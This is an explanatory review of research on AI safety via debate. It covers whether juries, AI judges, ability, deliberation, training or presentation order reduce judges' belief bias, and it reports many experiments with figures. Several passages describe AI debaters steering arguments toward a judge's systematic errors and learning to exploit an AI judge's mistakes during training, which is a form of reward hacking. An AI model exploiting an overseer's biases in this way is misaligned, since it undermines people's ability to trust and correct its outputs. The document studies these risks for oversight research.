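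A debater could exploit a judge's other cognitive biases as well as their prior beliefs. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which human judges' verdicts in AI debates were vulnerable to these other biases.

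## Do panels of judges, or AI judges, do better than one person?

Taking the majority verdict of several people who judge an AI debate removes many of the errors they make separately, but not the errors that most of them share, such as those caused by a common prior belief. Carro and colleagues found that panels of three human judges did slightly better than individuals, but panels in which most members had started with the wrong belief were still wrong more than half the time. AI judges usually know more than people do, but they share errors too, and debate did not reliably improve their verdicts.

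### What majority voting can fix

Suppose three judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake tells us nothing about whether the others are mistaken. The majority is right if all three judges are right or if exactly two are:

> 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 ≈ 0.65

If judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their errors independently, the majority verdict of a panel of seven would be right 71 per cent of the time, and that of a panel of several hundred would almost never be wrong. This is the Condorcet jury theorem. It also implies that larger panels do worse when each judge is wrong more often than right. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a panel of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a panel of seven 29 per cent.

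Real judges are more accurate on some questions than on others. Suppose they are right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions, but 30 per cent on the other half, where a widespread belief supports the wrong answer. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall.

| Percentage correct | Ordinary questions | Questions where a shared belief misleads | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
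| One judge | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| Panel of three | 97 | 22 | 59 |
| Panel of seven | 99.7 | 13 | 56 |
| Very large panel | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Larger panels do worse here, although someone who knew only the overall figure of 60 per cent would expect them to do better. They also look more trustworthy, because on the misleading questions they usually produce a clear majority for the wrong answer.

### Juries and a margin for error

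Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at AISI, applies this reasoning to AI debate in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* He argues that debate is vulnerable when a judge makes systematic errors, because the debaters can steer the argument towards those errors. He proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but can amplify a bias that the jurors share.

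Steering makes the problem worse than the table suggests. If a debater could raise the share of debates that depend on misleading questions from half to three quarters, a single judge would be right 45 per cent of the time and a panel of seven only 34 per cent.

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving suggests changing the rules of debate so that it can tolerate some systematic errors. Suppose judges are wrong on at most 1 per cent of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may replace the judge's answers to questions that come up in the debate with his own, as long as his rule for doing so would affect no more than 1 per cent of questions. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors that small, so an argument that depended on a single doubtful judgment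 would fail.

It is unclear which set of questions the 1 per cent should apply to. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters would ask. Judges might be right on 99 per cent of normal questions but wrong on most of the strange ones that debaters learn to ask. Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, asked how anyone could measure the error rate when nobody knows the right answers. He also worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on the claim under debate. For example, questions about one vaccine might make up far less than 1 per cent of all questions, so Bob could overrule every answer that supported Alice.

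Larger teams with more time and expertise could partly check the error rate. Developers could also raise Bob's allowance until debates stopped being useful and then lower it slightly, but this would base the allowance on practicality rather than safety. Belief bias is a difficult case for the proposal because mistaken beliefs tend to cluster by subject. A judge could be wrong on very few questions overall but on nearly all those that matter in a particular debate.

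### Panels of human judges

AISI's open research questions include whether developers would get better verdicts by pooling several people's answers, weighted by confidence, or by letting people talk before they decide. Carro and colleagues tried both methods on their questions about technology.

The researchers formed panels from people who had already taken part in three experiments, sorting those who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before reading the debate and 62.5 per cent after. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent, and the latter was the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with human judges.

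Both gains of 19 points were statistically significant, but they overstate how much voting helped. Individuals in the same experiments had improved from 48 to 59 per cent, and the panels started lower because voting reduces the score of judges who are wrong more than half the time. Three independent judges who are each right 59 per cent of the time would be right 63 per cent of the time as a panel, which is almost exactly what majority voting achieved. With only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, and weighting votes by confidence produced the right answer in two more groups than majority voting.

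The next table compares accuracy after the debate for people who began with the right or wrong general belief about the technology. It groups panels by what most of their members believed.

| Percentage correct after debate | Individuals | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right general belief | 70 | 83 | 86 |
| Wrong general belief | 44 | 42 | 44 |
| All | 59 | 63 | 65 |

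Voting helped only where most members already had the right general belief. The individual figures cover all 324 people who read a debate in the three experiments, while the panels include only 216 of them, so small differences between the two mean little. But the pattern is what we would expect from voting if judges are right more than half the time in one case and less than half the time in the other.

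Carro and colleagues had balanced their sample, so only half their panels had a majority with the wrong belief. A developer's pool of judges might be less balanced. If 80 per cent of the public held a misconception, about 90 per cent of randomly chosen panels of three would have a majority who held it. A developer could reduce that risk by choosing panel members who disagree, without knowing which side was right.

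Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy in two experiments. In one, 127 people read a debate, answered alone, and then talked in small groups in an online chat room for three to ten minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, but the groups did not have to agree. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, with seven people switching to a wrong answer and six to a right one. In the other experiment, 105 people each joined a discussion with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54 to 57 per cent, but the change was not significant. People's confidence rose by about five points in both experiments.

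### When discussion helps

These results fit poorly with Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning. They hold that people reason mainly to persuade others and to assess what others tell them. When people defend an opinion, they look for reasons in its favour and settle for weak ones, but they are more demanding about other people's reasons. Bias should therefore do less harm in a group whose members disagree, because they check one another's arguments.

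Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested part of this theory in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). People solved reasoning problems, gave arguments for their answers, and then judged what they thought were other people's arguments about the same problems. One of these arguments was their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong. Thinking the argument was someone else's made them not only stricter but also better at spotting bad reasoning.

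Groups do much better than individuals on some logic problems, most famously the Wason selection task. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing on the back of the 4 could. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite an experiment in which about 9 per cent of people solved the task alone and 70 per cent in groups. In two other experiments, the figures were 9 per cent alone and 50 per cent in groups, and 20 per cent alone and 63 per cent in groups.

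Voting cannot explain this improvement. If each person has a 9 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of three will be right only 2 per cent of the time. A group of six would include at least one person with the right answer only 43 per cent of the time. Some groups in the experiment with the 70 per cent success rate therefore probably found the right answer even though no member had started with it. Massolo and colleagues also describe research by Trouche, Sander and Mercier on a different logic problem, which found that groups did well mainly because members exchanged arguments, not because they followed the most confident person.

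Belief bias seems harder for groups to correct. Massolo and colleagues gave 239 Argentine students eight syllogisms, two of each of the four usual types. About half worked alone, and the rest worked in groups of three to five that had to agree on each answer.

| Average number right out of two | Alone | In groups |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 1.05 | 1.37 |
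| Invalid, believable | 1.22 | 0.99 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 1.75 | 1.82 |

Groups did better on valid arguments but worse on invalid ones with believable conclusions, like the one about roses. Overall, they were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Students working alone accepted believable conclusions 29 percentage points more often than unbelievable ones, and for groups the gap was 34 points. Massolo and colleagues' measure of the effect of belief did not differ significantly between groups and individuals, so it does not support their conclusion that working in groups slightly reduces belief bias.

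The statistical tests counted each group member separately, although the group answered jointly. This turned about 30 groups into 120 independent cases, so the decline on invalid, believable arguments is less certain than it appears. In a second experiment, 115 other students solved the problems alone, then in groups, then alone again. Groups again did better on valid arguments, with no significant difference on invalid ones.

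Massolo and colleagues explain this with selective processing theory. If everyone in a group believes the conclusion, they will all look for a situation that fits it and are more likely to find one. One problem's conclusion was that some writers are not famous women. Nobody doubts this, so the group had no reason to look for a counterexample.

Carro and colleagues' groups probably faced a different obstacle, because their members could not easily prove an answer to one another. Someone who sees why the 7 card matters can show the others by pointing at the cards. But one of the technology questions was whether a European fusion reactor had released a record 59 megajoules, and someone who believed this could not prove it in a chat room. Psychologists have long distinguished problems whose answers people can demonstrate to one another from matters of judgment. The fusion question has a definite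 answer, but it is effectively a matter of judgment for people without access to the evidence.

The groups had also just read an AI debate. If discussion helps because other people raise objections a person would miss alone, the debate may already have provided most of that benefit. An experiment could test this by having some groups discuss the question without reading a debate first.

### Do AI judges escape the bias?

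Rahman and colleagues also ran their COVID-19 debates with AI judges. Some were instances of GPT-4o given personas based on details about the human judges, including their age, education, politics and views on masks and vaccines.

| Judge | Correct after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
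| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues see this as evidence that AI judges with human-like personas could supervise advanced models. But it is strange that a model playing a particular person, often one with false beliefs about the virus, would be more accurate than that person. The personas may not have reproduced people's biases very well. They gave the same verdict as the corresponding human judge in 66 per cent of debates. Two judges with these accuracy rates would agree about 61 per cent of the time if their errors were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the human judges slightly more often, at 68 per cent.

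The persona results therefore do not show that debate can correct a biased AI judge. They also do not show that a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, because GPT-4o was both the judge and the debaters.

Carro and colleagues used judges that were weaker than the debaters and found less benefit. Before reading any debate, the five commercial models they tested answered 85 to 93 per cent of the technology questions correctly, far better than people did even after a debate. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's score from 85 to 90 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 per cent, though this fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The other three models' scores changed little. The score of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

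The commercial models beat the human judges because they could already answer most of the questions. That is a good reason to use them on questions like these, but scalable oversight is for questions whose answers the judge does not know. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends first checking whether the AI critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If it isn't, its criticisms may give the judge little useful information.

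Knowledge does not remove belief bias either. Lampinen and colleagues gave language models the kinds of reasoning problems they gave people, and the models were also more accurate when belief and logic supported the same answer. Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but the result shows that AI judges can have the bias too.

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct an AI judge's mistaken belief. They instructed the judge models to hold either the right or the wrong general belief about each technology. The table shows how often judges with the wrong belief answered the specific questions correctly.

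| Judges with the wrong general belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% |

People improved more than any of these models, and two of the models became less accurate. However, the models were role-playing. They were instructed to answer from an assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, and some may have given more weight to the first instruction. A model told to doubt a claim about supersonic airliners may also already have information about Concorde, while a person who doubts the claim may never have heard of such aircraft.

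### Panels of AI judges

AI judges are cheap enough to use in large numbers, but their errors overlap. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models that judge whether answers are correct, gives a formula for how much correlated errors weaken a panel. If K judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average verdict is only as steady as that of this many independent judges:

> K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

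If the correlation between judges is 0.5, seven judges are equivalent to 1.75 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than two. In the study, the best panel of three models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, and the best single model was right 89.55 per cent of the time.

Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent judgments. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes 83 cases in which an AI judge was confident but disagreed with the reference answer. A panel of three other models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, agreed with that judge in 82 of them. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, which would make the models look worse than they were. Even so, a developer could not have used the panel to find the first judge's mistakes.

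In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus through discussion. The copies tended to give in to the majority. In discussions that did not require agreement, 25 per cent of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8 per cent of those in the majority. When agreement was required, 54 per cent of judges in the minority and 5 per cent of those in the majority changed theirs.

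Giving in to the majority helps if judges do it mainly when they are wrong. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority who had the right general belief abandoned a correct answer 26 per cent of the time, while those with the wrong belief adopted one only 18 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, the first group abandoned a correct answer 19 per cent of the time and the second adopted one 26 per cent of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 per cent. The experiment does not separate the effect of using different models from that of using different personas.

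### How closely AI judges resemble people

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models four political experiments previously done with 8,558 people. In one experiment, people's ratings of arguments about oil drilling and immigration followed their party's position more closely when they read that the two parties were far apart. The models' ratings of argument strength matched people's moderately well in that experiment and poorly in another, and some models often declined to answer. The models did not behave like partisans in the main tests, which is unsurprising because they were not instructed to support a party.

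A judge that ignores party loyalty could be better than a human one, but it would be a poor substitute for people in tests of how they react to an argument. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, found a similar gap between people and eight models, including GPT-5.5. They used an internet forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. Each model had to take the role of the person who wrote the post and say whether a reply would persuade them. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been wrong half the time. Replies that brought in new material persuaded people more often, while the models more often predicted that replies close to the original post would persuade. The people who wrote the posts may not have read some of the unmarked replies, which would make the models look less accurate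 than they were.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. If people and models make different mistakes, a panel of both could correct more errors than a panel of either alone. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only models. In Carro and colleagues' own study, however, discussions between people and AI models produced no clear gain.

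A further risk with AI judges is that models trained on their verdicts can learn to exploit the judges' errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained AI debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge. Debate reduced this exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's verdicts. But Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. A developer can run an AI judge millions of times during training, which gives debaters far more chances to find its errors than they would have with a panel of people.

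## Do intelligence, effort or training protect a judge?

People who score well on intelligence tests judge arguments more accurately than others, but their beliefs often sway them about as much. Thinking longer does not reliably help, because it can bring people's verdicts closer to what they already believed. Training has reduced belief bias in some experiments, although in one of them people wrote better reasons but still gave biased ratings.

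### Choosing judges by ability

Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested 157 and 122 people on syllogisms in two experiments. They also measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else. In one memory test, people did sums while memorising a list of letters. People with higher scores reasoned better overall, but they lost about as much accuracy as everyone else when belief and logic conflicted.

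Some earlier studies linked higher ability to weaker belief bias, but not all of them could separate belief bias from general skill at logic. Robison and Unsworth point out that a 1998 study by Stanovich and West used only syllogisms on which belief and logic conflicted. Suppose one person gets 90 per cent right when belief and logic agree and 70 per cent when they conflict, while another gets 70 and 50 per cent. The conflict lowers each person's score by 20 points, but a test with only conflict problems would make the first person look much less biased.

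That objection does not apply to all the contrary evidence. A 1999 study by Sá, West and Stanovich compared both kinds of problem and still found a link with ability. In *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, which used signal detection theory, people of higher ability were more accurate and less inclined to accept conclusions just because they were believable. So ability may reduce belief bias in syllogisms, but its effect on overall accuracy is more consistent.

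Willingness to think hard may matter as well as ability. Schubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *A diffusion model analysis of belief bias*, measured this willingness with a questionnaire on "need for cognition", roughly how much a person likes demanding mental work. Their problems involved an invented thing called a delp. In one, bicycles are faster than skateboards, delps are slower than bicycles, and delps are faster than cars. It follows that bicycles are faster than cars, though that is hard to believe. The first study had 41 participants, who judged whether conclusions were valid. The second had 133, who judged validity on half the problems and believability on the other half.

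| Percentage correct | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, judging validity | 80 | 58 |
| Study 2, judging validity | 85 | 65 |
| Study 2, judging believability | 90 | 77 |

Schubert and colleagues analysed the answers with a diffusion model, in which evidence builds up unevenly until it reaches one of two thresholds and the person decides. The drift rate measures how fast evidence builds up towards the right answer, and the distance between the thresholds measures how cautious the person is. Because the model uses response times as well as accuracy, it can distinguish someone who reasons efficiently from someone who just takes longer to be sure. In the first study, the average drift rate fell from 0.73 to 0.16 when belief and logic conflicted. People with a high need for cognition were no more cautious than others, so caution does not explain why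 they coped better with conflict.

The slower drift does not prove that belief impaired people's reasoning. Someone who simply tends to accept believable conclusions will also reach the right answer faster when belief and logic agree and more slowly when they conflict. The model classified answers only as right or wrong, so its results cannot distinguish this tendency from poorer reasoning.

In the second study, people judged validity less accurately when it conflicted with believability, by an average of 20 points. More intelligent people were more accurate overall, but their drop was not clearly smaller (a correlation of −0.09). The drop was slightly smaller for people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who like thinking (−0.20). The two correlations did not differ significantly, so the study does not establish that need for cognition protects people better than intelligence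 does. A correlation of −0.20 is also weak. As a rough estimate, choosing the half of the participants who most liked thinking would have reduced the average drop by only two or three points.

People who are willing to think hard may also apply that effort unevenly. In *Better but still biased*, Trippas, Pennycook and colleagues (2015) tested 191 Canadian undergraduates on syllogisms. They measured ability with tests that included vocabulary and number problems, and thinking style with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Students who scored higher on either measure reasoned better. Thinking style also accounted for some students' tendency to reason more accurately about unbelievable conclusions than about believable ones. Trippas and colleagues probably used the same students' scores later, when they compared more and less reflective people in the meta-analysis, so the two results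 are not independent. The measures of ability and thinking style also overlap, because problems with tempting wrong answers take some ability to solve.

These results are compatible with Schubert and colleagues' finding, because people who like to think may be less likely to accept a conclusion just because it is believable, but still check conclusions most carefully when they doubt them.

### Intelligent people and their own opinions

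Intelligence seems to offer even less protection when people judge arguments about their own opinions. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), Stanovich, West and Toplak reviewed research on myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when producing or evaluating arguments. They found that it had very little relation to intelligence.

In one experiment, Americans read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should ban it. The difference was just as large among more intelligent participants. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody had a chance to notice the inconsistency.

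The same pattern appeared when people had to produce or judge arguments. Perkins and colleagues found that intelligence was a much better predictor of how many arguments people could think of than of how many they thought of against their own position. Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to find faults in badly designed experiments. People with greater verbal ability gave better criticisms, but like everyone else they were harsher on results they disliked, and by the same amount. When Stanovich and West asked students to grade other students' reasoning about abortion, the students favoured reasoning on their own side, and those with low IQs were no more likely to do so.

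Most of these participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, which makes any correlation with ability look smaller. Stanovich and colleagues accept this, but reply that several of the correlations were zero rather than merely small. In two experiments with 1,484 students, Stanovich and West found that thinking dispositions made little difference to myside bias either. Enjoying hard thinking may therefore help people with syllogisms without making them fairer to their opponents.

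Stanovich and colleagues attribute the contrast to the instructions people receive. Experimenters who use syllogisms usually tell people to assume the premises are true even if they seem false. More intelligent people are better at ignoring a belief when they know they have to. Participants in the car experiment and the abortion task got no such instruction, so the intelligent ones had no more reason than others to set their opinions aside.

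This is plausible, but instructions are probably not the whole explanation. Taber and Lodge told students to put their feelings aside, and the most politically knowledgeable were still often the most biased. Syllogisms also have definite answers that an able person can work out, since a counterexample proves an argument invalid. No comparable test settles how strong an argument about abortion is. A clever judge may be right about a flaw in an opponent's argument but have looked for flaws only on that side.

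Expertise can have the same limitation, because knowing a subject helps a judge recognise false premises but also supplies objections to use against the other side. The policy professionals who read Rand Paul's article on the flat tax were about as open to persuasion as the public, which suggests that expertise does not always make people defend their views harder. However, the experiment measured changes of opinion, not how well the professionals could tell good arguments from bad ones.

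### Does more thinking help?

Giving people more time to think has not consistently reduced belief bias. It should do so under the common view that belief supplies a quick answer and logic a slow one. Trippas and colleagues found that belief affected accuracy only when people had time to reason. Schubert and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Evans, Handley and Bacon in which shorter presentation times did not increase belief bias, and a 2017 study by Newman, Gibb and Thompson suggesting that extra time can make people rely more on belief.

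People can sometimes process logic quickly. When Schubert and colleagues asked people to judge only whether a conclusion was believable, accuracy was 90 per cent when logic and belief gave the same answer and 77 per cent when they conflicted. People had therefore probably started on the logic before they finished judging believability. The diffusion model analysis suggested that more intelligent people had more trouble ignoring logic. The logical answer may come to mind early for them, so their advantage on syllogisms may not always come from resisting a tempting answer.

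Paying people to be accurate does not seem to solve the problem. Crane's (2015) doctoral thesis, *Debiasing Reasoning*, describes an argument by Arkes that payment does little to reduce errors caused by associations in memory, such as belief bias. People who make these errors often feel confident and can easily justify their answers, so a reward gives them little reason to reconsider. On some other judgment problems, rewards have made performance worse.

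More worryingly, able people may use extra thought to find better excuses. The best-known evidence comes from Kahan and colleagues, who asked people to interpret tables of invented data. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem.

| | Cities where crime rose | Cities where crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
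| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and 84 per cent of those without, so the data support gun control. A hasty reader might conclude that gun control increases crime, because crime rose in 223 cities with it and 107 without it, but the table includes more cities with gun control.

Kahan and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers did better on such tables than people who were bad with numbers when the table was about a skin cream or the correct answer suited their politics, but not when the correct answer went against their politics. Political disagreement about the data was therefore greatest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning skills to protect their political identity.

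The finding has not replicated well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list ten earlier attempts, of which one succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. Kahan and colleagues had blamed failures on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a representative panel of Americans, twice as many as in the original study, on gun control and four other political issues.

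People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer was welcome or not. On gun control, the original topic, the effect of politics was about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. This reversed the original pattern, although the evidence for a reversal was weak. Most of the 9-point effect remained when Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for people's prior beliefs about the policy, so political identity probably had some influence of its own.

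Choosing numerate judges would therefore make verdicts on data more accurate but not less partisan. Robison and Unsworth similarly found that ability raised accuracy on syllogisms but left the effect of belief about the same size. However, the tables had correct answers, so the study provides little evidence about whether numerate people are better at judging arguments that involve no calculation.

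### An experiment on deliberation

People who are good with numbers differ from others in many ways, so comparing the two groups cannot isolate the effect of deliberation. In two studies reported in *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) instead randomly assigned Americans to different conditions for judging arguments. Participants read six arguments, three for and three against human-caused climate change, and said how far they agreed with each. Some had unlimited time. Others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time, which was meant to leave little capacity for deliberation.

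Bago and colleagues also measured people's beliefs about climate change separately from their party. This matters because most Republicans in the studies believed that people cause climate change. The table shows how much more or less people agreed with the arguments against climate change when they were free to deliberate.

| Effect of deliberation on agreement with arguments against climate change | Study 1 | Study 2 |
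|---|---|---|
| People who believed in climate change | −8 | −9 |
| People who denied it | +13 | +10 |
| Republicans who believed in it | −6 | −6 |
| Republicans who denied it | +14 | +14 |

Deliberation brought people's judgments closer to their own prior beliefs, whichever party they supported. Republicans who believed in climate change became less favourable to the arguments against it, when they should have become more favourable if they had used the extra thought to defend their party. Deliberation moved believers towards the scientific consensus and deniers further from it.

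Bago and colleagues think the participants were probably trying to be accurate, and used the time to check each argument against what they already believed about the subject. But the researchers acknowledge that the participants may instead have used it to find excuses for those beliefs, and that the main results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Deliberation made no significant difference to how people judged the arguments in favour of climate change. A further survey of 4,733 people found that these arguments were more familiar than those against it, and that deliberation had the most effect on the least familiar arguments. Bago and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people were not defending their beliefs, since they would presumably defend beliefs about familiar arguments more strongly. The inference is weak, because someone who has met an argument before may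 already have an excuse for dismissing it, while a new argument takes time to explain away.

The time limit may have affected reading as well as thinking. The argument against climate change that Bago and colleagues print as an example is more than 150 words long, so reading all of it in 28 seconds would have required a speed of over 300 words a minute. Some people may have answered after reading only the opening sentences. At a conference in June 2025, researchers announced plans for a replication, with steps to reduce sampling bias and a second stage that would vary people's motives. The conference summary, SIPS's *Motivated Reasoning* (2025), says the original study suggests that elaborate reasoning enhances motivated reasoning, which is a stronger claim than Bago and colleagues made.

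Telling judges to think harder, whatever their motives, should improve the verdicts of those who are well informed about the subject but may worsen the verdicts of those who are not. For poorly informed judges, it is better to supply reliable information first, as Bago and colleagues recommend for climate change.

### Instructions to reason logically

The simplest form of training is to explain the task better. Barston, who worked on the 1983 experiments, gave people extended instruction in how to interpret logical statements, but belief still had more effect on invalid arguments than on valid ones. In 1992, Newstead and colleagues had more success with instructions stressing that a conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises, not just be possible.

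Evans, Newstead, Allen and Pollard then tried to repeat that success in *Debiasing by instruction* (1994). In their first experiment, people who received instructions about logical necessity remained biased. The second copied the 1992 procedure exactly, including the problems that had neutral conclusions, and belief again had a significant effect. In the third, elaborate instructions that did not specifically mention necessity reduced the effect of belief. From the combined results, Evans and colleagues concluded that elaborate instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it. Which part of the instructions reduces the bias is unclear, since the version that left out necessity worked better than the version that stressed it.

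Even this modest success may not have involved better reasoning. Crane reports that Heit and Rotello repeated the experiment in 2014 and analysed it with signal detection theory. The instructions changed people's response criterion but not their discriminability. A better-placed criterion can improve accuracy, but only up to the limit set by discriminability.

In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Caravona and colleagues agree that earlier attempts to remove belief bias often failed or did not replicate, but they blame how experimenters communicate the task. A subtle change to the instructions greatly improved accuracy, even among people without training. If they are right, some apparent belief bias is a misunderstanding of what the experimenter is asking. A misunderstanding would be easier to fix than a fault in reasoning, but clearer instructions would not help a judge who understands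 the task and is still swayed by belief.

General warnings seem to do less than specific advice. According to Crane's review, telling people about a bias and asking them to resist it has been ineffective, perhaps because they are unaware of the associations that mislead them. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston found that advising people to "consider the opposite" worked better than asking them to be unbiased. Macpherson and Stanovich (2007) combined this advice with information about the bias and saw some improvement. The advice gives judges a specific task, such as asking how they would have rated a study if it had found the opposite result, while judges who merely try to be fair may believe they already are.

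### Practice and courses

Practice can help with syllogisms and similar problems. In Schubert and colleagues' second study, conflict between logic and belief impaired judgments of validity by 1.34 standard deviations in the first quarter of the problems and 0.85 in the last. Participants had received feedback only on a few practice problems beforehand. Crane describes a 2013 study by Ball in which practice and feedback both improved performance, but Ball did not separate discriminability from the response criterion. In an older experiment by Johnson-Laird and Steedman, people did better on a second test two weeks after the first, which shows that skill at logic can last that long. The experiment did not vary whether the conclusions were believable, so it doesn't show whether resistance to belief bias lasts.

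Training in logic does not necessarily help people resist a tempting answer. Moutier, Angeard and Houdé (2002) studied matching bias, the tendency to choose whatever a rule mentions, such as the A and the 4 in the four-card problem. Crane reports that general training in logic had no effect, while training people to inhibit the tempting response improved their performance. People may know enough logic to solve a problem but not notice that they need to use it.

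Statistical training has carried over to new problems more successfully. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) found that people who had taken a statistics course or a short laboratory training session did better on later problems that required statistical inference. A central principle in this research is the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample is usually a better guide than a small one. Someone who has learned it should give more weight to a survey of a thousand car owners than to a neighbour's complaint about one car.

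Neilens, Handley and Newstead's *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes* (2009) tested whether training on the law of large numbers reduces belief bias. People judged everyday arguments whose conclusions agreed with their beliefs, conflicted with them or were neutral. After the training, their written justifications showed no belief bias, but their beliefs still affected how they rated the arguments' strength on a scale.

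Neilens and colleagues think people apply their training only when the form of the answer makes them deliberate, as writing a justification does but marking a scale does not. People may instead have learned what a good justification looks like without being much influenced by it. Either way, a developer who read only the judges' written reasons could conclude that training had worked even though their scores were as biased as before. In a second experiment by Neilens and colleagues, instructions meant to make people reason without regard to context did not reduce the influence of belief. This is another reason to doubt that a warning alone would make intelligent people judge everyday arguments fairly.

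Feedback may help train judges if they also have to say how sure they are. Crane cites a classroom study by Renner and Renner in which students became more accurate only when they both rated their confidence and learned immediately whether they were right. This training requires questions with known answers. Judges of advanced AI systems will face questions that nobody can answer for them, so they would have to practise on easier questions and apply the skill to harder ones.

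Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues compared trained judges with untrained ones in their AI debates. The closest to a trained group was Rahman and colleagues' debate judges, who had practised on consultancies, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the practice helped. Recchia and colleagues tested one form of help, GPT-4's guidance on how to check its own answers, and found that it did not improve accuracy. A proper test of training would randomly assign some people to it before they judged debates on subjects they were mistaken about, then compare the groups' verdicts as well as their written reasons.

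## Does the way an argument is presented change the verdict?

Belief bias disappeared in one set of experiments when students saw two syllogisms side by side and had to pick the valid one. The evidence for other changes of format is weaker. Some have improved people's understanding of arguments, but in studies that didn't measure bias. In an experiment on eight political issues, the bias persisted despite a change of format.

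### Premises before the conclusion

In the 1983 experiments, students who started from the premises when they thought aloud were less biased than those who started from the conclusion, but the students had chosen where to start. If the starting point caused the difference, showing people the premises first should reduce belief bias, because they would begin reasoning before they saw the conclusion.

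Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999), in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, tested this with 80 students and the 1983 materials. A computer showed half the students the premises and then the conclusion, the usual order, and showed the other half the conclusion first. Some students in each half saw everything at once, while others waited three seconds for the second part.

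| Percentage accepted | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premises first | 89 | 69 | 78 | 35 |
| Conclusion first | 59 | 50 | 63 | 23 |

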